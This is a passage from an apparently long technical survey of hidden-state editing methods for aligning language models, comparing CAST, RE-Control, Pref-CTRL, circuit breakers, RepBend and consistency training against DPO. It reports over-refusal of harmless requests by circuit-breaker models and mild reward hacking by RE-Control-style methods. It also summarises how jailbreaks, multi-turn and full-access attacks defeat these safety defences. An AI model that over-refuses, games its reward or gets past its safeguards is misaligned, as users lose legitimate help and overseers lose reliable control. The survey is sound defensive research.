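| LION, summaries | 71.39 | 84.67 | 78.03 | 67.48 | 79.10 | 82.81 |

On GPT-J summaries, CAST scored 0.39 points below DPO when it edited every position. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 3.91 points behind to 3.12 points ahead, so the two are close but may not be equal. With LION, CAST was 5.57 points behind DPO when it edited every position and 1.86 points behind when it edited only the prompt. On GPT-J, CAST lost most of its advantage over BiPO when it edited only the prompt. The choice of positions therefore matters a good deal, and the better choice differs between the two models.

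Although the edited model scored 0.00 for exact answers, 82 percent of its outputs contained the right answer along with other text. In one case the answer was "Jane Conrad" and the output was "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist." One possible reason is that the edit keeps pushing the model towards the passage after it has given the answer. Applying the edit only to the prompt raised the exact score to 64.65, well above DPO's 43.99. The exact score therefore partly measures whether a method makes the model answer briefly, as BiPO did on both models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the looser measure is also flawed, because it counts outputs that mention the passage's answer in order to deny it.

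Zhang and colleagues state that they did not match training data or compute across methods. The DPO models were checkpoints that other developers had trained on their own data and released. CAST used 240 training pairs for the questions and 8,192 for the summaries. The search for good settings was also uneven. For the summaries, the team trained edits for 16 heads, tested each on 40 posts, reviewed the results by hand and kept eight. For LoReFT, they tried one set of layers on GPT-J and two on LION. LoReFT scored below the starting model on LION, which suggests that its settings did not suit the task. CAST's ten-point lead over BiPO on GPT-J is large enough to be interesting, but it could come from the choice of heads, the low-rank form of the edit or the extra selection.

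A third task used GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. CAST with constant vectors at four heads matched DPO's sentiment score while shifting the model's token probabilities slightly less (a KL divergence of about 0.0166, against 0.0183 for DPO). BiPO and LoReFT did not reach that score at any strength tested.

CAST can also be added to a model already trained with DPO. Zhang and colleagues applied the edits they had trained on the SFT model to the DPO model, adjusting only their strength. On GPT-J, with edits at every position, the win rate rose from 62.11 to 68.55, a gain of 6.4 points with an interval from 3.5 to 9.5. On Qwen2-7B, the percentage of outputs that included the passage's answer rose from 79.30 to 89.31. The gain with LION was at most 2.3 points and could be zero. Surprisingly, training new edits on GPT-J's DPO model helped less than reusing the old ones,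 with a win rate of 63.96.

DPO had therefore left room for improvement. The combined model also benefits from CAST's preference pairs and its search over heads and strengths, so its improvement does not necessarily mean that hidden-state edits do something DPO cannot. Continuing DPO on the same pairs would show how much of the 6.4 points comes from the extra data.

### RE-Control: a learned reward at run time

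BiPO and CAST set their edits during training. RE-Control, introduced by Kong, Wang and colleagues in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024), trains only a small network that predicts reward, then uses it to compute the edits as the model generates text.

1. Sample several responses to each training prompt from the frozen model.
2. Score each complete response with a reward model.
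3. Record the last-layer hidden state at every token of every response.
4. Train a network $V$, with two or three layers, to predict the final reward from each hidden state. At the last token, the target is the actual reward. At earlier tokens, the target is the network's own prediction for the next token.
5. At run time, before each new token, calculate in which direction the hidden state would have to move to raise the predicted reward fastest. Move it a small step that way, and repeat a set number of times.
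6. Choose the token from the edited hidden state, then continue with the next one.

If $s$ is the original hidden state and $u$ the edit, which starts at zero, each repetition of step 5 is

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\, \nabla_s V(s + u)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose $s$ is (1.0, 2.0), the predicted reward is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.4, −0.2). With a step size of 0.5, the hidden state moves to (1.2, 1.9), and the predicted reward rises to about 0.7. The next repetition uses the gradient at the new point.

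The network $V$ does the same job as the value model in PPO, so RE-Control keeps two of the four models from classical RLHF, the reward model and the value model, but does not train the policy. It is also prone to reward hacking, which PPO limits with a KL penalty. Kong and colleagues instead restrict the size and number of steps. When they took too many steps, the diversity of the text and its coherence with the prompt fell almost to zero.

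They tested the method on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on SHP, a Stanford dataset of Reddit questions with preferred and dispreferred comments. GPT-4 judged whether each response was better than the preferred response in the dataset. The baselines include a fixed vector, derived from a linear prediction of the reward, and controlled decoding, which uses predicted rewards to choose between candidate tokens. The table gives win rates in percent:

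| Method | Dialogues, Vicuna-7B | Dialogues, Falcon-7B | SHP, Vicuna-7B | SHP, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 57.6 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 56.3 |
| Fixed vector | 64.3 | 52.6 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
| Prompt asking for helpful, harmless answers | 66.0 | 52.3 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| Controlled decoding | 74.6 | 49.6 | 41.0 | 64.0 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 |
| RE-Control with the prompt | 80.3 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 77.0 |

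RE-Control beat the fixed vector by 5 to 14 points. With Vicuna, its lead over controlled decoding on the dialogues is too small to mean much, since the standard error with 300 prompts is about 2.5 points. A prompt alone did nearly as well as RE-Control on SHP with Vicuna, but combining the two helped in every case.

Kong and colleagues attribute part of this success to editing hidden states, which they consider more flexible than changing token probabilities. Their experiments edit only the last layer, so they give little support for that explanation. In their formula, a single matrix turns the edited state into token scores, so the edit changes only those scores and influences later text only through the token the model picks. Edits at a middle layer, as in BiPO, also affect what later layers compute.

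On Vicuna, RE-Control achieved an average reward of 6.21, compared with 6.09 for PPO and 6.05 for DPO, both trained with LoRA adapters. The unsteered model scored 5.89. Measuring by reward favours RE-Control because it directly raises predicted reward at every token, while DPO doesn't use a reward model.

*Pref-CTRL* puts the preference pairs back into the training of $V$. As Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, point out, RE-Control scores each response separately and never uses the information that people preferred one response to another. They keep the original loss and add two terms. The first compares the predictions at the ends of the two responses in a pair:

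$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(V(s^{\text{pref}}) - V(s^{\text{rej}})\big)$$

The margin term is the reward-model loss from RLHF, applied to a network that takes hidden states as input. The other term, the squared difference between $V$ for the model's own response and $V$ for the preferred response, is meant to keep the two predictions from differing too much. It is needed because the margin term alone lowered some win rates below those of RE-Control.

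Ashrafi and colleagues used three language models as judges. The win rates from GPT-5.1, again in percent and against the preferred human responses, were:

| Test | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 53.5 | 53.7 | 56.3 |
| SHP, Hermes-3-8B | 60.9 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Dialogues, Vicuna-7B | 73.3 | 74.6 | 81.2 |
| Dialogues, Hermes-3-8B | 73.1 | 73.6 | 75.8 |

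Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in every comparison, but usually by very little. With 1,000 test prompts, the 0.2-point gain in the first row is a difference of two responses. The paper marks this gain as statistically significant, which is hard to believe. The other two judges also rated Pref-CTRL above RE-Control in every comparison, with the largest gain, 6.7 points, from the Llama judge on SHP with Vicuna. On two datasets not used in training, the gains were about 2 points.

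Ashrafi and colleagues conclude that Pref-CTRL matches DPO, but GPT-5.1 preferred DPO in all four tests, by 2 to 7 points, and each of the other two judges preferred it in three. On the dialogues with Vicuna, all three judges favoured DPO, while the reward model gave Pref-CTRL a higher average score (−5.29 against −5.59). The same reward model had supplied the scores for training $V$, so this looks like a mild case of reward hacking. This mismatch is also a reason to discount the reward scores in the earlier comparison between RE-Control, PPO and DPO.

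On the dialogues with Hermes, simpler methods scored close to Pref-CTRL's 73.6 percent, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several responses and a reward model picks one, scored 72.1 percent. Conditional Activation Steering (also abbreviated CAST) scored slightly higher than Pref-CTRL, at 74.7 percent.

### A fixed vector, an input-dependent edit and an adapter

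Freezing the weights makes less difference than it might seem. Adding the same vector to every hidden state at a layer has the same effect as giving that layer a constant bias term, which a developer could store with the weights. CAST's low-rank edit can also be written as a change to the weights when it applies at every position:

$$P_i\Big(h + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k_i}} B_i A_i h\Big) = \Big(P_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k_i}} P_i B_i A_i\Big) h$$

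The second term in the bracket on the right is a low-rank addition to a frozen matrix, like a LoRA adapter. The equivalence does not hold for prompt-only editing, because the model uses the same weights for the prompt and the response. It also does not hold for RE-Control, whose edit depends on the hidden state through a separate nonlinear network.

The methods differ more clearly in their training signal. RAHF trains its adapter to match target hidden states. BiPO and CAST choose edits based on how they change the probabilities of whole responses, which makes them closer to DPO with very few trainable parameters. RE-Control uses a learned reward, so it is closer to RLHF. Of the four methods other than RAHF, only PaLRS also takes its direction from a difference between hidden states, and it has no loss that measures how that direction affects the output.

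A fixed vector may be enough when the preferred change is about the same each time, as in answering briefly from a passage, where BiPO did very well. CAST's low-rank edit did much better than BiPO on GPT-J in summarization, where the better response depends on which details of the post matter. RE-Control's lead over a fixed vector fits this pattern, as does the advantage of contrast vectors over reading vectors on TruthfulQA. The methods in all these comparisons also differed in other ways, such as the layer or how the vector was found, so the results support this explanation but don't rule out others.

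An adapter like RAHF's can also produce a different shift for each input, at several layers, without a second network at run time. It is still unknown whether this is worth the extra training, because none of these experiments included RAHF as a baseline. Anyone who has already trained RAHF could test this directly with fairly little extra work. They could average its difference vectors at each target layer, add the averages to the original model at run time, and compare the win rate with that of the finished adapter. If the two rates were equal, a fixed vector at each layer could replace the adapter.

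## Circuit breakers: training hidden states to resist harmful requests

RAHF and most of the steering methods aim to improve responses in general. Researchers have also trained hidden states specifically to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, even when a user tries to get around its refusals. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) keeps LoRRA's basic design but replaces its loss.

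*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* argues that RLHF and DPO teach a model to refuse but leave intact the hidden states that produce harmful text. An attacker who gets past the refusal can still trigger them. Circuit breakers instead disrupt those hidden states whenever harmful content appears, so the prompt that led to it should matter less.

### Two losses and a schedule

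The first loss, called representation rerouting, applies to harmful texts. Let $h^{\text{orig}}$ be a hidden state in the original model and $h^{\text{cb}}$ the one for the same token and layer in the model with its adapter. The loss is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{h^{\text{cb}} \cdot h^{\text{orig}}}{\|h^{\text{cb}}\|_2\, \|h^{\text{orig}}\|_2}\right)$$

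Suppose the original hidden state is (3, 4). The adapter has no effect at the start, so the similarity is 1. If training moves the hidden state to (5, 0), the similarity falls to 0.6. It is 0 at (4, −3), which is at right angles to the original. The opposite direction, (−3, −4), has a similarity of −1, but the loss is 0 both there and at a right angle, so training doesn't push the hidden state past a right angle.

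The second loss applies to ordinary texts and keeps their hidden states where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \big\| h^{\text{orig}} - h^{\text{cb}} \big\|_2$$

Training minimises $c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r$, with weights that change over the $T$ training steps:

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

Here $\alpha$ is an overall weight, not a steering strength. With $\alpha = 10$ and 150 steps, the weight on the disruption loss falls from 9.5 at step 15 to 7.5 at step 75 and 5 at the end, while the weight on the loss that protects ordinary behaviour rises from 0.5 to 2.5 to 5. A low weight on the second loss does little harm early in training, because the adapter has barely changed the model and there is little to correct.

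### Moving away without a destination

The second loss is RAHF's loss with a steering strength of zero, since its target is the model's own original hidden state. RAHF moves every hidden state towards a specific target, but the first circuit breaker loss only moves harmful hidden states away from their original direction. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to the original, and the loss is equally low for all of them.

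As a result, a model under attack often starts a harmful response and then switches to meaningless text. That is acceptable when any failure to help counts as success, but it wouldn't be for most preferences. For example, neither loss has a term that favours the plain answer to the sky prompt. Both answers are harmless, so they would go into the set of ordinary texts, and the second loss would preserve the model's tendency to write the technical one. Treating the technical answer as harmful would train the model to break down partway through a correct explanation of light.

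Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful hidden states towards a fixed random direction, following an earlier method for removing knowledge from models. This training failed to converge with Llama-3. With Mistral, it lowered attack success further than the cosine loss did (2.8 percent against 7.0 over six tests), but it also reduced the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1. They left the use of a more meaningful direction, such as that of a refusal, to future work.

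### Data and layers

To build the harmful set, Zou and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write harmful requests and responses, then removed examples too similar to the test questions. The ordinary set contains general conversations from the UltraChat dataset and requests from the XSTest benchmark that look harmful but aren't.

Llama-3 needed two changes to the training data because it already refuses most harmful requests. The team removed the requests from some harmful examples and kept only the responses, so that the hidden states would reflect harmful content rather than an impending refusal. This lowered average attack success from 5.8 to 2.5 percent over six tests. They also added refusals to the ordinary set so that training would preserve them. Leaving those refusals out lowered attack success further, to 0.6 percent, but reduced general ability.

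The rerouting loss acts on layers 10 and 20, and the adapters are in all linear layers from 0 to 20. Training takes 150 steps with 16 examples each. For harmful examples, the loss covers the user's text as well as the response, unlike in LoRRA and RAHF.

### Attack success and general ability

The main tests use HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, under nine kinds of attack and with no attack. The attacker succeeds if the model gives a harmful response. The refusal-trained baselines are the original Mistral and Llama-3 chat models. The adversarially trained baseline is R2D2, a Mistral model trained to withstand one particular kind of attack.

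| Measure | Mistral-7B, refusal-trained | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, refusal-trained | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with no attack (%) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Average success, ten tests (%) | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Highest success in any test (%) | 95.0 | 68.7 | 23.3 | 91.2 | 9.6 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
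| Six-benchmark average | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Ordinary requests refused (%) | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Circuit breakers cut average attack success by about 90 percent and reduced general ability very little. R2D2 did better against the attack it had trained on, which succeeded 7.8 percent of the time against R2D2 and 11.2 percent against circuit breakers, but it did much worse on average. R2D2's lower MT-Bench score is harder to interpret, because it had only supervised fine-tuning and did not start from the same chat model.

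The drawback, shown in the last row, is that Llama-3's refusal rate for ordinary requests nearly tripled. The test used 500 real user requests without toxic content, so the increase amounts to about 20 extra refusals.

Circuit breakers also cut the share of harmful tool calls that a Llama-3 agent agreed to make from 58 to 8 percent, while a prompt asking for safe behaviour cut it only to 29 percent. In a model that accepts images, circuit breakers lowered the attack success rate from 91.0 to 14.3 percent.

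A classifier may provide much of the benefit without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained a small one on the same data to detect harm from the model's hidden states and stop the response. Across five tests on Mistral, attack success averaged 14.3 percent with the classifier and 11.2 percent with circuit breakers. On Llama-3, the averages were 6.8 and 3.1 percent. The attacks did not target the classifier, and an attacker who knew about it might be able to evade it too.

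No baseline applies DPO or RLHF to the harmful examples used to train the circuit breakers. The results therefore show that the adapter adds protection to an existing chat model, but they do not show that hidden-state training uses those examples better than preference training would.

### Later tests of circuit breakers

Other researchers soon found much higher attack success rates. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100 percent in a test with full access to the model, but cautioned that this may not carry over to more realistic conditions. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats that result as part of the standard that new hidden-state defences have to meet, and warns that testing a defence with attacks not adapted to it makes it look stronger than it is. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found that every kind of defence it compared remained somewhat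 vulnerable to adapted attacks.

A company that keeps its weights private can largely discount attacks that need full access. Multi-turn attacks are a more serious problem because any user can try them. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated multi-turn attacks on the released Llama-3 model with circuit breakers and recorded a success rate of 54.2 percent. The attacks succeeded only slightly more often against the original Llama-3. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model judged success and didn't always agree with the researchers' criteria, but it is far above the 3.8 percent average for single-turn tests. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

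Circuit breakers sometimes protect better than this in longer conversations. *X-Boundary* (2025), which proposes another hidden-state method, reports that the two methods tied for the lowest attack success rate on a different multi-turn test with Llama-3. But X-Boundary's average rate of refusing harmless requests was 20.05 percent lower.

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports over-refusal. The released circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 answered only 52.4 percent of a set of harmless requests that resemble attacks, compared with 92.0 percent for the original model. The two models scored almost the same on XSTest, but that result is less informative because XSTest was part of the circuit breakers' training data. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained circuit breakers on their own data, the model answered 89.2 percent of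 the harmless requests, which suggests that the over-refusal comes more from the choice of ordinary training examples than from the loss.

Their retest also found that the released Mistral and Llama-3 models both answered 13.44 percent of HarmBench requests with no attack, well above the original figures of 4.9 and 1.2 percent. Identical rates are odd for two different models, and one may be a copying error.

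Two papers from 2026 give conflicting results. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Llama-3 responded safely to 84 of 100 adversarial prompts without circuit breakers and to 65 with them. This is the only one of these tests in which circuit breakers made a model less safe, and the difference is too large to be chance. But the result deserves little weight until someone repeats it, because the paper promotes a rival method and says that circuit breakers move hidden states towards a predefined refusal direction, which the original loss does not do. *TraceRouter*, which also presents a rival method, reports that circuit breakers stopped 97.3 percent of attacks on a model that accepts images, compared with 99.6 percent for TraceRouter.

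### Representation bending

Yousefpour and colleagues developed RepBend, which trains a LoRA adapter with four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 - \alpha \|v_u\|_2 - \beta\, \cos(A_u) + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

- $v_s$ is the shift that the adapter causes in hidden states on safe texts, which training keeps small.
- $v_u$ is the shift on harmful responses, which training makes large.
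- $\cos(A_u)$ is the average similarity among the adapted model's hidden states for texts that begin with a harmful request.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's token probabilities on safe prompts have moved from the original ones.

The third term comes closer to specifying where the hidden states of harmful responses should move. It makes hidden states more similar across a group of texts that includes both refusals and harmful responses. Because the first term already keeps the refusals near their original hidden states, the third should move the harmful responses towards the refusals. Removing the third term made Llama-3 considerably less safe.

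Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit breakers and, unlike the circuit-breaker paper, included SFT and DPO baselines trained on safety data. In the table, "plain" harmful requests contain no attack, some "mixed" requests contain one, and harmless look-alikes resemble attacks.

| Model and training | Plain harmful requests answered (%) | Mixed harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless look-alikes answered (%) | MT-Bench |
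|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.94 | 53.00 | 100.00 | 7.72 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 4.69 | 15.49 | 96.80 | 5.98 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 25.63 | 36.45 | 99.60 | 7.57 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 16.25 | 16.29 | 97.60 | 7.58 |
| Mistral-7B, RepBend | 1.56 | 8.95 | 93.60 | 7.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 22.19 | 15.49 | 92.00 | 7.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 1.56 | 10.15 | 90.80 | 6.88 |
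| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 3.13 | 0.67 | 28.40 | 7.54 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3.75 | 7.88 | 89.20 | 7.74 |
| Llama-3-8B, RepBend | 0.31 | 7.34 | 89.20 | 7.71 |

RepBend has the best overall balance on both models. After DPO training, Mistral refused barely enough harmful requests, while Llama-3 refused far too much, including most of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. These results may be due more to the settings than to DPO itself, because the DPO runs made one pass over the data at a single learning rate, whereas the team searched over learning rates, training lengths, layers and loss weights for RepBend.

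Comparing RepBend with negative preference optimization (NPO), a relative of DPO that trains only on dispreferred responses, gives better evidence for training hidden states. Attacks that use only text succeeded less often against NPO, averaging 1.2 percent on Mistral and 1.1 percent on Llama-3, compared with 3.5 and 3.0 percent against RepBend. For attacks that use access to the model's internals, the averages rose to 13.6 and 26.5 percent against NPO but were only 2.8 and 3.3 percent against RepBend. NPO also refused far more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Its weakness against internal attacks is what one would expect if output training leaves harmful hidden states in place, though NPO is only one output-based method.

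RepBend has not had the independent testing that exposed weaknesses in circuit breakers. In one of the RepBend paper's own additional tests, attacks with full access to the model still succeeded on 23.75 percent of HarmBench requests for Mistral and 39.06 percent for Llama-3. Yousefpour and colleagues also found that RepBend is sensitive to its loss weights and that further fine-tuning on harmful data restores the harmful behaviour.

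### Training towards the response to a plain request

A model that refuses a plain harmful request already has suitable hidden states for the disguised version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use them as a target. Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\| h_{\theta,t,\ell}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\text{init},t,\ell}(p_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2\Big]$$

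Here $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the plain request and $p_{\text{wrapped}}$ is the same request with misleading text around it. The target comes from the model before training, and the average is over all layers and the final tokens that both prompts share. Like RAHF, ACT gives each hidden state a specific target, but it uses no preference pairs or steering strength.

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which fine-tunes the model to give the wrapped request the same response it gave the plain one. They also trained with DPO on preference pairs made from the responses to the plain and wrapped requests. The largest model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was far closer to a frontier system of its time than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the other experiments.

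On that model, attack success averaged 38.1 percent after ACT and 5.7 percent after BCT. ACT did less damage to helpfulness, with the model answering 88.3 percent of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 75.5 percent after BCT. Training with both losses gave nearly the same result as BCT alone. Across the models, DPO often reduced attack success as much as BCT or more, but it led to more refusals of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to fail or to be clearly better than BCT, and they acknowledge that neither happened.

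They also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, which is closer to an everyday preference about responses. ACT and BCT reduced it about equally well. DPO was very effective on the smallest model but was the least effective method on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison with LoRA adapters and two more internal targets, attention patterns and the activations inside feed-forward layers. Training on attention patterns gave the largest improvement on jailbreaks, averaged over five models, though its difference from ACT was within the margin of error. BCT, the output-based method, did better on several other problems. For one kind of attack, the internal losses provided almost no training signal, while BCT eliminated the attack's effect. In long conversations where the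 user kept rejecting Gemma-3-27B's answers, BCT nearly eliminated the model's increasingly distressed responses, but all three internal methods made them more common than before training.

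## What each method changes inside the model

RAHF, DPO and PPO have different training targets, but they could cause similar changes inside a model. An adapter trained on hidden states also changes the output probabilities, and DPO training also changes the hidden states. To compare the methods, researchers need to know how each one shifts the hidden states and which parts of the network produce the shift.

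### Steering vectors and adapters as changes to a layer

Much of a transformer consists of linear layers, which multiply an input vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and may add a fixed vector $b$, the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the common ways of changing such a layer in one formula:

$$h_{\text{out}} = (W + m\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m\,\Delta b)$$

Here $m$ sets the strength of the change. A steering vector is equivalent to changing only the bias, by $\Delta b$. LoRA leaves the bias unchanged and sets $\Delta W = BA$, so its shift, $m\,BAh$, depends on the input.

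With a rank of 1, $B$ is a single column $b_1$ and $A$ a single row $a_1$, and the shift (for $m = 1$) is

$$b_1\,(a_1 \cdot h)$$

The adapter adds a multiple of the fixed direction $b_1$, and the input's dot product with $a_1$ sets the multiple. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a rank-1 adapter as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. For example, if $b_1$ is (0.2, −0.1) and $a_1$ is (1, 0.5), an input of (1, 2) has a dot product of 2 with $a_1$, so the adapter adds (0.4, −0.2). An input of (1, −4) has a dot product of −1, so the adapter adds (−0.2, 0.1), which is in the opposite direction.

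A rank-8 adapter like RAHF's adds up eight such terms, each with its own direction and its own weight. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the options compare as follows:

| Change to the layer | Shift in the output | What varies with the input | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | $\Delta b$ | Nothing | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | $b_1(a_1 \cdot h)$ | Size and sign | 8,192 |
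| LoRA, rank 8 | $\sum_{k=1}^{8} b_k(a_k \cdot h)$ | Size, and direction within eight dimensions | 65,536 |
| Full fine-tuning | $\Delta W h + \Delta b$ | Size and direction | 16.8 million |

An adapter can also behave almost exactly like a steering vector. If some component of $h$ has nearly the same value for every token, training can make $a_1$ pick out that component, so the dot product hardly varies. A method that uses LoRA may therefore have learned either a fixed shift or one that adapts to the input.

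The limit of eight directions applies to one matrix, and the effect on the whole model can be much richer. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, work this out for attention. A token at position $i$ attends to position $j$ according to the dot product of a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$. If adapters change both, the new dot product is

$$(q_i + \Delta q_i)\cdot(k_j + \Delta k_j) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot \Delta k_j$$

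The last three terms depend on the tokens at one or both positions, so the same adapter can change attention differently in every text. LoRRA adapts the query and value matrices but not the key matrix, so for given inputs to a layer, only $\Delta q_i \cdot k_j$ remains of these terms. It still varies with both tokens.

Xu and colleagues also compared the forms experimentally by training steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct changes to one layer's weights on two chat models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, using the same objectives for each form. They then varied $m$ and measured the log-odds between an answer that expresses a concept and one that expresses its opposite. For all three forms, the log-odds grew roughly in proportion to $m$ at first, then levelled off. The similar curves support treating the forms as one family, though two interventions can have the same effect on a pair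 of answers and still act through different later layers.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, which is hard to reverse, from steering, which a developer can switch off at any time. This difference holds for full fine-tuning but matters less for LoRA, because a developer who keeps the adapter separate can remove it too.

### Why DPO looks like steering

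DPO has no term for hidden states, but its loss has a simple relationship to the last one. Let $h$ be the vector that enters the model's final matrix, and let $e_y$ be the row of that matrix for token $y$. The score for the token is $e_y \cdot h$, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = e_y \cdot h - \log \sum_j \exp(e_j \cdot h)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every candidate token. Subtracting the log-probability of a dispreferred token $y^-$ from that of a preferred token $y^+$ cancels it, much as $Z(x)$ cancels in the derivation of DPO:

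$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}) \cdot h = v \cdot h$$

The gap between the two tokens is the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector $v$. Suppose the output vectors are (1.0, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9), so that $v$ is (0.4, −0.4). With a hidden state of (2, 1), the gap is 0.4, and the preferred token is 1.5 times as likely as the other. Adding $v$ moves the hidden state to (2.4, 0.6), which raises the gap to 0.72 and the ratio to 2.1.

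For this one-token comparison, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the hidden state is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,v$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the implicit rewards. Reducing the loss means moving $h$ along $v$, with the same weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ that appeared in the sky example. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, accordingly describe DPO as a steering-vector perturbation. In the form that Jafari and colleagues give, the claim is

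$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d^*$$

where $h_0$ is the hidden state before training and the direction $d^*$ is approximately the same for every input.

The identity for two tokens is exact, but extending it to a single direction $d^*$ is an approximation. As Jafari and colleagues note, $v$ changes with the pair of tokens. If one pair contrasts "Air" with "The" and another contrasts "Sure" with "As", their vectors may point in very different directions. A shared direction exists only if the vectors from many pairs agree on average.

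Whole responses add a second complication. In the sky example, the plain answer begins "Air scatters" and the technical one "The intensity". Both first tokens follow the same prompt, so the identity holds there. The next comparison is between "scatters" after "Air" and "intensity" after "The". These come from different hidden states, and the sums over the vocabulary no longer cancel. In general,

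$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = v_1 \cdot h(x) + \sum_{t \ge 2} \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t \ge 2} \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

when the responses differ from the first token on. The part with a single direction covers one token, and everything else that makes the plain answer better for a six-year-old lies in the two sums.

DPO also changes the weights, and it affects the hidden states only through them. For a small weight change $\delta$, the hidden state for input $x$ shifts by about $J(x)\,\delta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the weights. This matrix depends on the input, so the same weight change can produce different shifts in different texts. The linear estimate fails for large weight changes.

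The identity doesn't distinguish DPO from other methods either, because it follows from the softmax function. If it makes DPO a form of steering, then supervised fine-tuning and PPO are forms of steering too. Supervised fine-tuning on $y^+$ alone pushes the hidden state along $e_{y^+}$ minus the probability-weighted average of all output vectors. PPO's basic update has the same form, with a size and sign that depend on the reward.

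Jafari and colleagues provide some evidence on how much of DPO's effect a single direction can explain. They used the DPO loss to train LoRA adapters on all four attention matrices, with preference pairs for many concepts. For each concept, they compared the average shift in hidden states with the vector from contrastive activation addition, the averaging method that BiPO improved on. The two were very similar for some concepts and less so for others. The less similar cases show that DPO training does not always produce the vector that averaging finds, though, as they acknowledge, the shift could still follow some other fixed direction.

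### How much a fixed shift can reproduce

A more direct test is to replace a trained model's weight changes with constant vectors and measure how much of the improvement remains. Meral and colleagues did this for image generators tuned with reinforcement learning. They froze the original model, added the same set of vectors to its layers for every prompt, and fitted the vectors to reproduce the tuned model's output. On six image models, the vectors recovered between 90.0 and 96.3 percent of the gain in reward. For one of the base models, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the adapter they replaced.

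The vectors carried no information about the prompt, yet they helped the model draw whatever text or objects the prompt asked for. The frozen network's attention and feed-forward layers mixed the constant shift with the representation of each prompt, so the same shift affected the output differently depending on the prompt.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers found the vectors. Vectors made by averaging the differences between the tuned and original models' activations recovered only 12 to 79 percent of the gain on the six models. For the model tuned to render text, the researchers removed the averaged direction from the fitted vectors, and what remained kept 96 percent of the gain from the fitted vectors. The average change in activations can therefore be a poor guide to the change that improves the output, which is a reason for caution about PaLRS and other methods that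 subtract averages.

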